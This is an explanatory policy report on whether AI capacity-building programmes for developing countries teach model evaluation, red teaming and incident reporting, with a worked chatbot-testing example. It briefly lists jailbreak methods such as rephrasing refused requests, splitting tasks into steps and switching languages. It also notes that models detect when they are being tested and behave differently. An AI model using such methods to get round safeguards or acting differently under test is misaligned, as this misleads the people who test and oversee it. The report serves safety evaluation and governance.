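# Do AI capacity-building programmes in developing countries pass on safety evaluation practices?

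## AI capacity building and the three safety practices

AI capacity building is help that enables a country to develop, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, UN bodies and companies offer it to developing countries in the form of training, computing power, data, models, money or advice. People who finish a training programme can expect to gain some deployment skills, meaning the ability to choose, adapt, install and use an existing AI system. Finding out whether that system is safe takes other skills, and three practices matter most. Model evaluation is systematic testing, by a stated method, of what a model can do and how often it behaves unsafely. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. Incident reporting is recording harms and near misses involving AI and telling someone who can act on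 them.

The United Nations Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) divides what countries need into foundations (computing power, data sets, models, digital literacy and AI skills) and enablers (a national strategy and international cooperation). The AI skills are design and development (building new models), deployment (adapting existing models to a problem) and adoption (using AI tools at work). Testing is not listed separately, though the list is open-ended and good engineers test what they build. A programme could still cover all three kinds of skill without anyone learning to measure how often a system fails.

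In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI counted the capacity to evaluate and govern AI among the factors that decide whether a country benefits from it, according to the UN Innovation Network's online summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also described three routes to AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists them as using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building one's own. Each route calls for somewhat different testing.

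Providers of AI capacity building include UN agencies, governments, development banks and companies. Whitehead's *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg* (2026) reports that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) brought young innovators from five African countries to Johannesburg in December 2026 for a five-day workshop on building AI solutions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has promised short- and medium-term programmes for other developing countries. The United States backed a Chinese-led UN resolution on AI capacity building in 2024, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Development banks and companies often work together. For example, according to allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026), the African Development Bank, UNDP, Google and Apolitical (an online learning platform for civil servants) offer African public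 officials a free course.

### How the three practices work

To evaluate a model, evaluators first decide what counts as a failure. They then write or adapt prompts and agree on how to grade the answers. They need access to the model, either through an API (a connection, usually paid, that lets software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers) or by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Test software sends the prompts and stores the answers. People grade the answers, or another language model grades them and people check its work. The evaluators calculate a failure rate and compare it with a limit they set beforehand, and whoever is responsible for the system decides whether to release, repair, restrict or withhold it.

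Much of the software for safety evaluation is free. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, names Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Petri from the company Anthropic. Computing can be expensive. Stanford University's HELM project sent more than 17 million queries to compare 30 models across 42 scenarios. It paid about $38,000 for access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time on open ones. Dias says that evaluating a medium to large model usually takes four to eight graphics processors. Sending a few hundred prompts to one chatbot through an API costs a tiny fraction of what HELM spent, so people are likely to be scarcer than computing for a small test.

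Red teaming produces a list of failures rather than the rate that an evaluation produces. The team receives a target and some idea of the harm to look for, then tries to cause that harm by methods such as rephrasing a refused request, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or switching language halfway through. Team members record the exact wording of each successful attack, pass it to the people who can change the system, and then attack again. Some attacks need only an ordinary chat window, while others need special access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, warn that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low. The result depends on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools that the model under test can use.

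Incident reporting begins after a system goes into use. For example, a nurse who notices that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose saves the conversation, notes the time and the version, and reports it to the deployer, the organisation that put the system into use. The deployer judges how serious the case is and may switch the system off. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the deployer also tells the developer, the organisation that trained or modified it, and where a regulator or shared database exists, the report goes there too. This process requires a form, a recipient and a rule about who has to respond, but no graphics processors.

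Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count, which matters for training. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define an incident by its consequences, such as physical injury or loss of property. By that definition, the dangerous dose is not an incident if the nurse catches it in time. Bengio and colleagues use a similar definition in one place, but their glossary also includes potentially harmful failures. A course built on the narrow definition would teach people to discard near misses, even though these can reveal a problem before it harms a patient.

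All three practices can contribute to AI assurance, which Dias defines as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Assurance also includes audits and certification.

### Frontier testing and application testing

"Safety testing" can refer to two quite different jobs. One is testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers do much of this work themselves. Some governments also back AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems and develop testing methods, and a number of these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Testers need expertise in fields such as biology and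 computer security, and often need access that ordinary customers do not get.

Many developers have published frameworks that set out in advance what they will do in response to test results. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, Meta committed not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and OpenAI committed to halt development at its "critical" level until specified safeguards were in place. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed such a threshold. One weakness of the tests is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. The Next Web (2026) reported the UN panel's observation that the companies that build the technology still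 handle many of the safety assessments.

Application testing checks whether a finished product, such as a farming adviser or a clinic chatbot, is safe for the people who will use it, in their language and for their purposes. The deployer, a ministry or a hired tester can do it, usually with only ordinary access. The test covers the whole system: the model, its instructions, filters and interface, and any documents it draws on. Dias considers such tests essential in developing countries, where companies often build applications on open models from elsewhere, because testing the model alone misses risks that later modification and the surrounding components introduce.

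A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other. A model that is poor at weapons design can still give a patient the wrong dose in Swahili. Language is a common source of problems. The UN panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and, in some languages with little training data, safety protections that users can bypass more easily. It advises testing models in local languages, including dialects, before a public service adopts them (Boechat, 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*).

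For a country that mainly uses foreign systems, application testing is the more immediate need and the easier skill to acquire. But local engineers who modify open-weight models become developers themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple modifications can defeat a model's safeguards, so these engineers should repeat some of the original developer's tests.

Ethics training and impact assessment differ from the three safety practices. Ethics training teaches principles such as fairness and privacy. An impact assessment considers whom a project might affect and how badly, and a ministry can complete one without sending the system a prompt. Both are useful, and an impact assessment can, for example, reveal which failures to test for. Training in AI governance is also separate from testing. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, gave Indonesian officials courses of two and four days on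 frontier risks, comparative regulation and policy tools. As Dias describes them, the courses prepared people to write rules for AI, and the description does not mention participants testing a system.

Rich countries don't offer a complete model to follow. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that, among the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, 83% have bodies responsible for AI governance in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

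### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinic in East Africa plans to offer patients a chatbot that answers health questions in English and Swahili. Before launch, its staff test the chatbot with 200 prompts in each language. Clinicians judge 4 of the English answers (2%) and 20 of the Swahili answers (10%) unsafe.

Two hundred prompts are only a sample of what patients might ask, so each rate needs a margin of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one, and it behaves well when failures are few. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

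(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for the rate of unsafe answers is about 0.8–5.0% for English and 6.6–14.9% for Swahili. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Even with no unsafe answers in 200, the interval would extend to about 1.9%.

Suppose the clinic had decided beforehand to accept at most 4% unsafe answers. The Swahili version clearly fails. The English version has not clearly passed because its interval extends above 4%, so the staff need to test more prompts (20 unsafe answers in 1,000 would give an interval of about 1.3–3.1%). A sensible clinic would withhold the Swahili version, send those patients to a nurse, look for the fault, and test the repaired version on new prompts. The intervals cover only sampling error, not clumsy translation or careless grading. If the staff deliberately chose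 hard questions, 10% is not the rate patients would see in ordinary use.

To produce this result and use it, the clinic needs:

- a clinician who can define "unsafe" so that a second grader would reach the same verdict
- Swahili speakers who know how patients actually describe symptoms, both to write prompts and to grade answers
- someone to run the test software and keep a record of versions and settings
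- someone who can calculate the interval and knows what it leaves out
- an engineer who can tell whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the clinic's documents
- a manager with the authority to delay the launch
- a named person to receive reports from nurses once the chatbot is in use.

A course in deployment skills would cover the software and some of the fault-finding. The language work is easy to underestimate. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an English-language test for social bias. Before the first experiment, they checked the question templates by hand, hired annotators to confirm that the questions made sense in India, translated them into seven languages, had human translators check the output and devised new metrics.

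### Depth of transfer

Programmes differ in how fully they pass on a safety practice, and a yes-or-no answer would hide most of that difference. This comparison therefore uses a five-level scale called depth of transfer, which was created for this purpose and is not an established measure. Each practice is rated separately because a programme may teach red teaming thoroughly and leave out incident reporting.

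| Level | What it means | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The programme contains nothing on the practice | Complete course materials, or accounts from people who ran or took the programme |
| Mentioned | A document names the practice as an aim or topic | A mandate, plan or announcement |
| Taught | Trainees receive instruction in how to do it | A syllabus, manual or recorded lesson |
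| Practised | Trainees do it on a real or realistic system | Records of an exercise |
| Held | A local body does it without the trainer and acts on the results | Later independent tests, and the decisions that followed |

"Absent" is the hardest level to prove. People's Daily's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) gives the number of places and the five-year period but not the course contents. It does not mention safety testing, but the courses may still cover it. Searching for the term "AI assurance" can also miss relevant work. Most of the practitioners Dias interviewed said that people in developing countries seldom use the term and usually call the same work "responsible AI", "trust and safety" or "compliance".

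A China Daily commentary on China's global AI governance plan is an example of "mentioned". It lists platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments alongside joint laboratories and training programmes, but does not indicate who would learn to carry out the assessments. A red-teaming playbook from UNESCO and the organisation Humane Intelligence counts as "taught" because it gives definitions and step-by-step instructions, though its publication does not show how many readers have ever attacked a model. Singapore's AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 counts as "practised" because it paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers, some of them from other South-East Asian countries, to test applications in ten industries. However, Singapore is a rich country, and one exercise with expert partners does not show what the participants could do alone.

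The Indian civil society group Tattle Civic Tech comes close to the "held" level. It took an existing international safety benchmark, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, and produced more than 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes, along with recommendations for improving the benchmark. Dias does not mention any decision about a product. The clinic would fully reach the "held" level if its own staff tested every new version and could refuse to install one.

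A mandate shows intent, a syllabus shows teaching and an exercise shows practice, but only later independent work shows that people kept the skill. *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such work from outside safety testing. In May 2026 Kedir Yassin Hussen, an Ethiopian academic just back from an AI computing programme in China, spent six days teaching its curriculum to colleagues and students at the University of Gondar. The account comes from FlagOS, the software project behind the programme's tools, which has an interest in reporting success, and six days of teaching soon after his return is weak evidence of what happened over the following year. The equivalent for model evaluation would be a test that former trainees designed and ran on their own, and a system that someone changed or held back because of it.

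## What mandates, pledges and funding plans ask for

Governments and UN bodies write mandates, plans and pledges before any teaching begins, and these texts are the easiest evidence to obtain. They can reach "mentioned" at most on the depth-of-transfer scale. A text that leaves out a practice gets no rating, because trainers can teach more than the mandate lists. The wording still matters because programme managers report to their funders on the aims in the mandate, and the fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General could make grants conditional on countries reaching set targets. If testing is not among the aims or targets, whoever designs the course decides whether to include it.

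### Resolution 78/311

The UN General Assembly addressed capacity building directly in resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which it adopted on 1 July 2024 after negotiations led by China. The resolution covers only civilian AI. In it, the Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" governments to act, but its recommendations are not binding.

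Model evaluation counts as "mentioned" only because the phrase "evaluation, testing" appears once, in the preamble's list of eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from pre-design to decommissioning. The operative paragraphs, which hold the recommendations, use a shorter list that omits evaluation and testing, which the preamble places between development and deployment. In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages states to include "the design, development, deployment and use" of AI in their national development plans.

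Paragraph 5 covers the help that richer countries should give, including policy exchanges, technology transfer, technical assistance, training of personnel, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. Any of these could include instruction in testing, and a joint laboratory would be well suited to it, but the Assembly did not name testing among the subjects. The closest it came was paragraph 7, on counteracting algorithmic bias and weighing benefits and risks before scaling up open-source AI. A government would have to measure bias in some way to counteract it. The resolution does not mention red teaming or AI incidents, and the reports it requests from UN agencies are on progress and challenges in capacity building.

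The Assembly already had a model for the omitted provisions in resolution 78/265, a text led by the United States and adopted in March 2024. That resolution recommended testing systems for risks before deployment and giving users and third parties a way to report AI incidents. Resolution 78/311 reaffirms it in its preamble, so a donor who wanted to teach testing could cite both, although neither makes testing part of the help that developing countries should receive.

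### The Secretary-General's financing plan

A year later, a United Nations report by Secretary-General António Guterres (A/79/966) set out ways to fund AI capacity building. The report is mainly about financing, but it also defines the minimum capacity a country needs and sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". The tiers are relevant to safety because each comes with a list of steps towards the next.

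| Tier | Typical situation | Steps on rules and risks on the way to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few usable data sets, no strategy or no plan to carry it out | A national strategy, a national AI centre, and a part in discussions of international norms and standards |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, first pilots in health, education and farming | Governance that gradually takes in ethics and human rights |
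| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, start-ups, a strategy in operation | Laws on discrimination, privacy, security, accountability and remedies |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in public services and business | Laws that manage existing and emerging risks |
| 4, "AI developers" | Training of large models and frontier research | None, as this is the highest tier |

The order of these steps is awkward for safety, because people in a tier 1 country already encounter AI in clinics and schools. Laws on accountability and remedies come as the country moves from tier 2 to tier 3, and laws on emerging risks come later still. This order is defensible for frontier testing, since a country without steady electricity has few AI systems to test and its officials have more pressing work. The case for delaying application testing is much weaker, because the first pilot in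 a clinic is already an occasion to test.

Guterres calls the capacity that a tier 0 country needs to get started "minimum irreducible AI capacity". It has six parts: skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. According to Stanford University figures cited in the report, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national strategy in 2024. The report divides skills into design, deployment and adoption, and suggests building them through training programmes, coding boot camps, incentives for graduates to stay in the country and visits by experts from the diaspora.

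The definition does mention safety. Alongside the six parts, it calls for basic policies and a technical setting that allows "safe experimentation with AI". Guterres does not say what that setting would include. The phrase could mean a protected environment where engineers test a system before the public uses it, or simply a secure server. He also says that the minimum capacity should give legislators, regulators and officials the knowledge to draw up effective laws and risk-based guidelines for industry, and that national strategies should identify the safeguards that sectors such as health care need. Regulators with this knowledge are more likely to demand test results, but reading a test report critically is a different skill from producing one.

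The full text contains nothing on testing models, red teaming or AI incidents. The word "evaluation" appears several times, always referring to the assessment of funded projects. Guterres explicitly mentions risk management and risk mitigation only for financial risks, in one passage on donations of digital assets such as cryptocurrency and another on swaps of debt for spending on AI. He also warns that an abundance of pilot projects may never grow, but he does not raise the possibility that one might grow before anyone has tested it.

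One of his examples comes closer. The German Agency for International Cooperation runs a five-module course in which policymakers develop algorithmic impact assessments, procurement guidelines and regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision). A sandbox can involve real testing, but the report credits the course only with the fact that more than 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure is surprising for individual officials, and because it counts strategies, it doesn't show whether anyone ran a test.

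#### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, to pay for the minimum capacity. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and help some of them go further. He expects the countries at these two tiers to be mostly least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, which together include 92 UN members. If the fund reached all 92, they would receive an average of about $11 million to $33 million each.

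Even the lower sum, $11 million, could cover testing. Stanford's HELM project paid about $38,000 for access to closed models, which is roughly a third of one per cent of that sum. Clinicians' and translators' time would cost more than $38,000, and testing open-weight models also requires graphics processors. But a programme could test a clinic's chatbot without giving up a data centre, so cost is a poor explanation for leaving testing out.

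How the fund would measure success matters more. Guterres recommends an annual public report on "changes in AI capability and usage" and how those changes affect development. Whoever designs the indicators could include the ability to test under "capability". But usage is much easier to count, and a ministry that withheld an unsafe chatbot would lower its own usage figure. Judged by usage alone, the clinic in the worked example would score higher by launching its Swahili version.

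The report recommends performance-based payments as an option, which could make some grants depend directly on results of this kind. Its model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which ties money to targets agreed in advance. For AI, the targets would be "capacity milestones". The report gives concrete milestones only in a related proposal, under which creditors would cancel debt in return for spending on AI. These are minimum computing infrastructure, a set number of trained AI professionals and a national strategy, none of which requires a country to test AI systems.

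This would be simple to change. A funder could, for example, require a national AI centre to test one public-service system in a local language, publish the result and record what the ministry did about it. The independent technical panels that would judge applications to the proposed fund could check that this condition was met. Nothing in the plan rules this out, and testing would become something a country had to show it could do, rather than a subject that a course might cover.

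The fund was a proposal for the General Assembly to consider. It would need an estimated $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. One suggested source is a donation by technology platforms of 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Guterres notes that several recent announcements in this field did not clearly identify where the money would come from. They came in a year when an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion fund.

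### The network of capacity-building centres

Guterres also invited governments to create centres for exchange and cooperation on AI and offer them to a UN-supported network. Unlike the fund, this network now exists, having opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 after nearly two years of preparation. It includes nearly 30 centres and organisations across 19 countries, according to Zong (2026) in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, which is also the network's name. The African Union and institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Senegal and other countries signed the framework at the launch. Zong's account comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, whose Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is a founding member and led work on the network's draft operating rules.

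The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) lists the network's stated tasks as developing training programmes, promoting open computing infrastructure and helping members share knowledge. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), Mehdi Snene, a senior UN adviser on digital technology, similarly called for open computing, data, models and collaboration, and for a way to match resources to needs. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, a summary of an India AI Impact Summit session that promoted the network, refers to shared data, regional computing centres and best practices. None of these descriptions includes safety testing.

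They are brief, though, and institutions in a network may do work that its launch statement does not mention. The Shanghai Municipal Government also reports that, over the previous year, the Fudan centre had run training modules on AI ethics, "security governance" and international cooperation for officials and researchers from developing countries. The network's mandate does not establish whether participants tested anything in those modules. Snene wants the network to produce measurable projects and to let experience of using AI in practice inform global rules. Shared test results from 30 centres in dozens of languages would serve both purposes, and the operating rules could still provide for them.

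The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance elsewhere in Geneva that week, on 6–7 July, with delegations from 163 countries. Delegates there took a wider view of capacity. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, describes how the co-chairs stressed moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to "develop, shape and govern" it. That phrase could cover evaluation, since governments that can't test AI have to rely on the seller's word. The next step would be for a funder to include evaluation in a grant.

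### Chinese plans and pledges

China presented a capacity-building plan in New York in September 2024 and offered ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which followed in July 2025, is broader and contains more on testing than either of the UN texts on capacity building. Three of its thirteen points are relevant.

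Under point 9, governments should take the lead in using reliable AI in public services such as health care, education and transport, and should regularly assess the safety of these systems. This is application testing where failures would do the most harm, and "regularly" implies that one test before launch is not enough. Point 10 calls for a "risk testing and evaluation system for AI" and for promoting information sharing and emergency response for safety risks and threats. Sharing information about threats overlaps with incident reporting, but the plan does not define an incident or specify a reporting channel or recipient. A generous reader would rate incident reporting as "mentioned". Red teaming does not appear.

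Unlike these two points, point 12 is about helping other countries. In it, China encourages leading AI countries to support developing ones by, among other things, "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". This makes safety assessment part of the capacity-building offer, which neither resolution 78/311 nor the Secretary-General's report does.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. This could encourage or discourage the development of local testing skills, depending on the terms. A developing country has a strong reason to train testers if both sides must prove their testers' competence before the arrangement starts, and its results will then be accepted abroad. If the arrangement only requires an importing country to accept the exporter's certificate, local testing becomes unnecessary. The importer may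 also inherit gaps in the original test. For example, a Chinese or American laboratory may have tested a model thoroughly, but never in Amharic. The plan does not specify which kind of platform China intends.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the English translation "safety assessment" is ambiguous. The assessment may check for dangerous medical advice, weak protection against hackers or content that the authorities prohibit. A trainee who learned only to check for prohibited content would have learned an evaluation method, but not one that protects patients.

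#### Five thousand places

President Xi Jinping made a more specific offer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 5,000 training and seminar opportunities for developing countries over five years; AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations; and help for 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. In the same speech, Xi recommended technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He presented these as principles for all countries and did not attach them to the training opportunities.

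An average of 1,000 places a year is seven or eight for each of about 130 developing countries, or about 38 per country over the whole period. If China gave every place to the 92 most vulnerable states, each would get about 11 a year, roughly the number of people the clinic in the worked example would need to test and supervise one chatbot. A place on a short seminar counts the same as a place on a much longer course.

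The direct effect on any one country will be small, and what former trainees do next matters more than how many are trained. If they go home and teach, as Kedir Yassin Hussen did in Gondar, a few training places a year can reach many more people. They will pass on what their own course covered. With so few people trained per country, a ministry could have nobody who has studied testing unless the syllabus includes it.

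Testing can also enter a programme through the recipient's existing practices. Meteorologists routinely compare forecasts with the weather that follows, so a national weather service that receives the MAZU weather system may well check its warnings against actual storms. This would be a form of model evaluation, done by people who learned it long before the programme began. A ministry of education that receives a tutoring chatbot has no comparable practice.

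China also released a plan on AI ethics at the same conference. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* describes the plan as promoting risk-based regulation and governance capacity building with developing countries, as well as research and open-source technology for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Free tools for measuring bias would directly help testers abroad. The measure on ethics education, however, concerns China's own schools and universities.

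#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an intergovernmental body to carry on this work, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the organisation aims to promote cooperation and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

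Eight more countries, including Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the agreement on 6 November (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was still working to bring the organisation into operation, so there is no record of projects to examine yet.

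Its priorities are public, however. Another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), lists capacity building first, through policy exchange, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, to make AI technology and services more accessible. The other two priorities are matching suppliers with users and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Safety testing is not among the listed activities. The report adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. A duty to test public systems before launch would be a restriction, and governments could disagree over whether it was necessary.

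Technical standards are a more promising route because they often contain test methods. The RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions and promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among its objectives. If members agree on a common method for testing health chatbots, for example, they will need people who can apply it, and funding to train them could follow. If members agree only on data formats that let products work together, they will need no more testers than before.

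### The American AI Exports Program

Since 2025, American policy has treated AI in other countries mainly as an export matter. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025), instructed the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Its stated aims are to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology and name the countries or regions they hope to supply. The government can then support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

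A package must include hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models and applications for uses such as health care, education or farming. It must also include measures to ensure the "security and cybersecurity" of the models and systems. A proposal without these measures is incomplete, which makes this requirement firmer than anything in the UN texts. The requirement could well lead to red teaming, because security specialists often test a system by attacking it.

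The requirement covers only security, which is one part of safety, and it applies to the seller. A chatbot that resists hacking could still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. If an American consortium does the security work before delivery, the buyer gets a more secure product, but its staff learn no new skills. The order does not require a consortium to teach them how to test the product. A government could negotiate for this training in its own contract, if its officials know enough to ask for it.

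In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked companies for advice on designing the programme. In February 2026 the programme gained the US Tech Corps, a Peace Corps scheme that sends technically skilled volunteers abroad, and the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative sits under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and supports industry-led standards and security research for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developing countries may adopt the resulting test methods because they arrive with American products. Local engineers would then have a method to learn, but American companies would have designed it largely around their own products and customers.

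The United States has refused to turn such standards into global obligations. At a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China took the opposite position. The American objection to common rules does not rule out training foreign testers, which a government can do without accepting any international authority over AI, but it makes a shared rule requiring exporters and importers to test less likely. The Center also notes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two largest suppliers evidently see some value in the practice for themselves, yet neither Xi's training pledge nor the American order on exports provides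 for teaching it to their customers.

Earlier American programmes paid more attention to testing, at least on paper. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to write a handbook on AI in global development. It was to apply the American government's AI Risk Management Framework, which advises testing systems before deployment and regularly during use, to conditions abroad. The two agencies published the handbook in September 2024. That month the State Department and eight technology companies also announced a partnership worth more than $100 million, but it covered computing access, training and local data sets, which are much closer to deployment skills than to testing. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and his administration closed USAID later that year, so the handbook had little time to influence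 anyone's training.

### How far the wording can be trusted

Evaluation appears in two of the six texts and organisations below, incident reporting loosely in one, and red teaming by name in none.

| Text | Model evaluation | Red teaming | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | Mentioned: "evaluation, testing" | Not named | Not named |
| Secretary-General's report (2025) | Not named; nearest words "safe experimentation" | Not named | Not named |
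| Chinese governance plan (2025) | Mentioned: "risk testing and evaluation system" | Not named | Mentioned loosely: "sharing of information" |
| Chinese training pledge (2026) | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, official summaries (2026) | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| US order on AI exports (2025) | Not named; nearest words "security and cybersecurity" | Not named | Not named |

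Diplomats who need nearly 200 governments to agree on a text leave out technical detail, and specific terms such as "red teaming" are among the first things they cut. The absence of testing from a General Assembly resolution is therefore weak evidence about the courses that follow. Its absence from the Secretary-General's report is stronger evidence, because that report is long and detailed enough to give a percentage for technology companies' donations and list examples of milestones. If its author had regarded testing as a separate need, the report would probably have mentioned it.

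Programmes can also do more or less than their texts ask. The German course covers sandboxes and impact assessment in more depth than the UN's definition of minimum capacity requires. China's call for regular safety assessment in public services has no budget, deadline or responsible body, whereas its 5,000 training places have a number and a date. Officials can easily check in 2031 whether China filled the places, but they would have to examine the courses and the graduates to find out whether anyone who filled them can test an AI system.

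## What government and UN courses teach

Timetables, lecture lists and participants' accounts come closer than any mandate to showing what trainees learn, although they vary in detail.

### Fifteen days in Shanghai

China's Ministry of Science and Technology hosted a training programme on AI capacity building for developing countries in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs China's national internet domain, organised it. The main public account comes from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG, 2026), whose secretary-general gave one of the lectures. The programme had 21 participants from 12 countries, including Ethiopia, Gambia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and Rwanda, and 18 lecturers from 17 universities, research institutes and companies.

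CGAIG names 17 of the lecturers and describes each lecture in a few words.

| Theme | Lectures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and industry | 8 | Steel production, health care, seismic exploration, machine vision, smartphones, internet services, multimodal AI (which handles images or sound as well as text), telecoms networks |
| Strategy and theory | 5 | Closed-loop AI systems, AI in the wider economy, China's governance model, innovation, the digital economy |
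| China's approach to governance | 1 | Balancing development and security |
| Standards | 1 | Current work on AI standards |
| "AI safety and governance" | 2 | Public administration, information management |

The two lectures under "AI safety and governance" seem to have had little to do with whether AI systems are safe. Ma Liang, a professor of government at Peking University, discussed the "intelligent transformation of public governance", which sounds like a lecture on how governments work once they adopt AI. Wu Lin, international business director at Midu Technology, outlined new approaches to managing information, which could mean anything from protecting records to monitoring online posts. The lecture on standards, by Cui Jing of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, is more likely to have covered test methods, but CGAIG mentions only "ongoing efforts".

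The summary gives only about a dozen words to each lecture, and the subject of the eighteenth is unknown, so the programme cannot be rated on any of the three safety practices, even as "absent". For example, Qi Peng of Tongji University, who spoke about AI and robotics for health care in developing countries, could have spent an hour on how to check a diagnostic system without the summary mentioning it. The summary is better evidence of the programme's emphasis. Nearly half of the named lectures were about applications, and the summary does not report that participants tested a model, although its safety heading would have been the obvious place to do so.

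Participants also visited Fudan University, the financial technology company Ant Group and the industrial supplier ZKH. CGAIG reports that they left with a deeper awareness of China's AI industry, governance and practical experience. Several wanted to pursue joint research and training with Chinese institutions, which could lead to more specialised work later.

The funding rules of China's Ministry of Science and Technology help to explain this emphasis. The ministry's *2026年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南* is a call for institutions to run courses in 2026. Its AI strand covers new uses in fields such as energy, manufacturing, medicine and farming, and the stated purpose is to improve developing countries' ability to use AI and to promote its spread. Courses must last at least 15 consecutive days and have at least 20 trainees, all with work experience. The April programme meets both minimums almost exactly,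 though its funding may have come from elsewhere.

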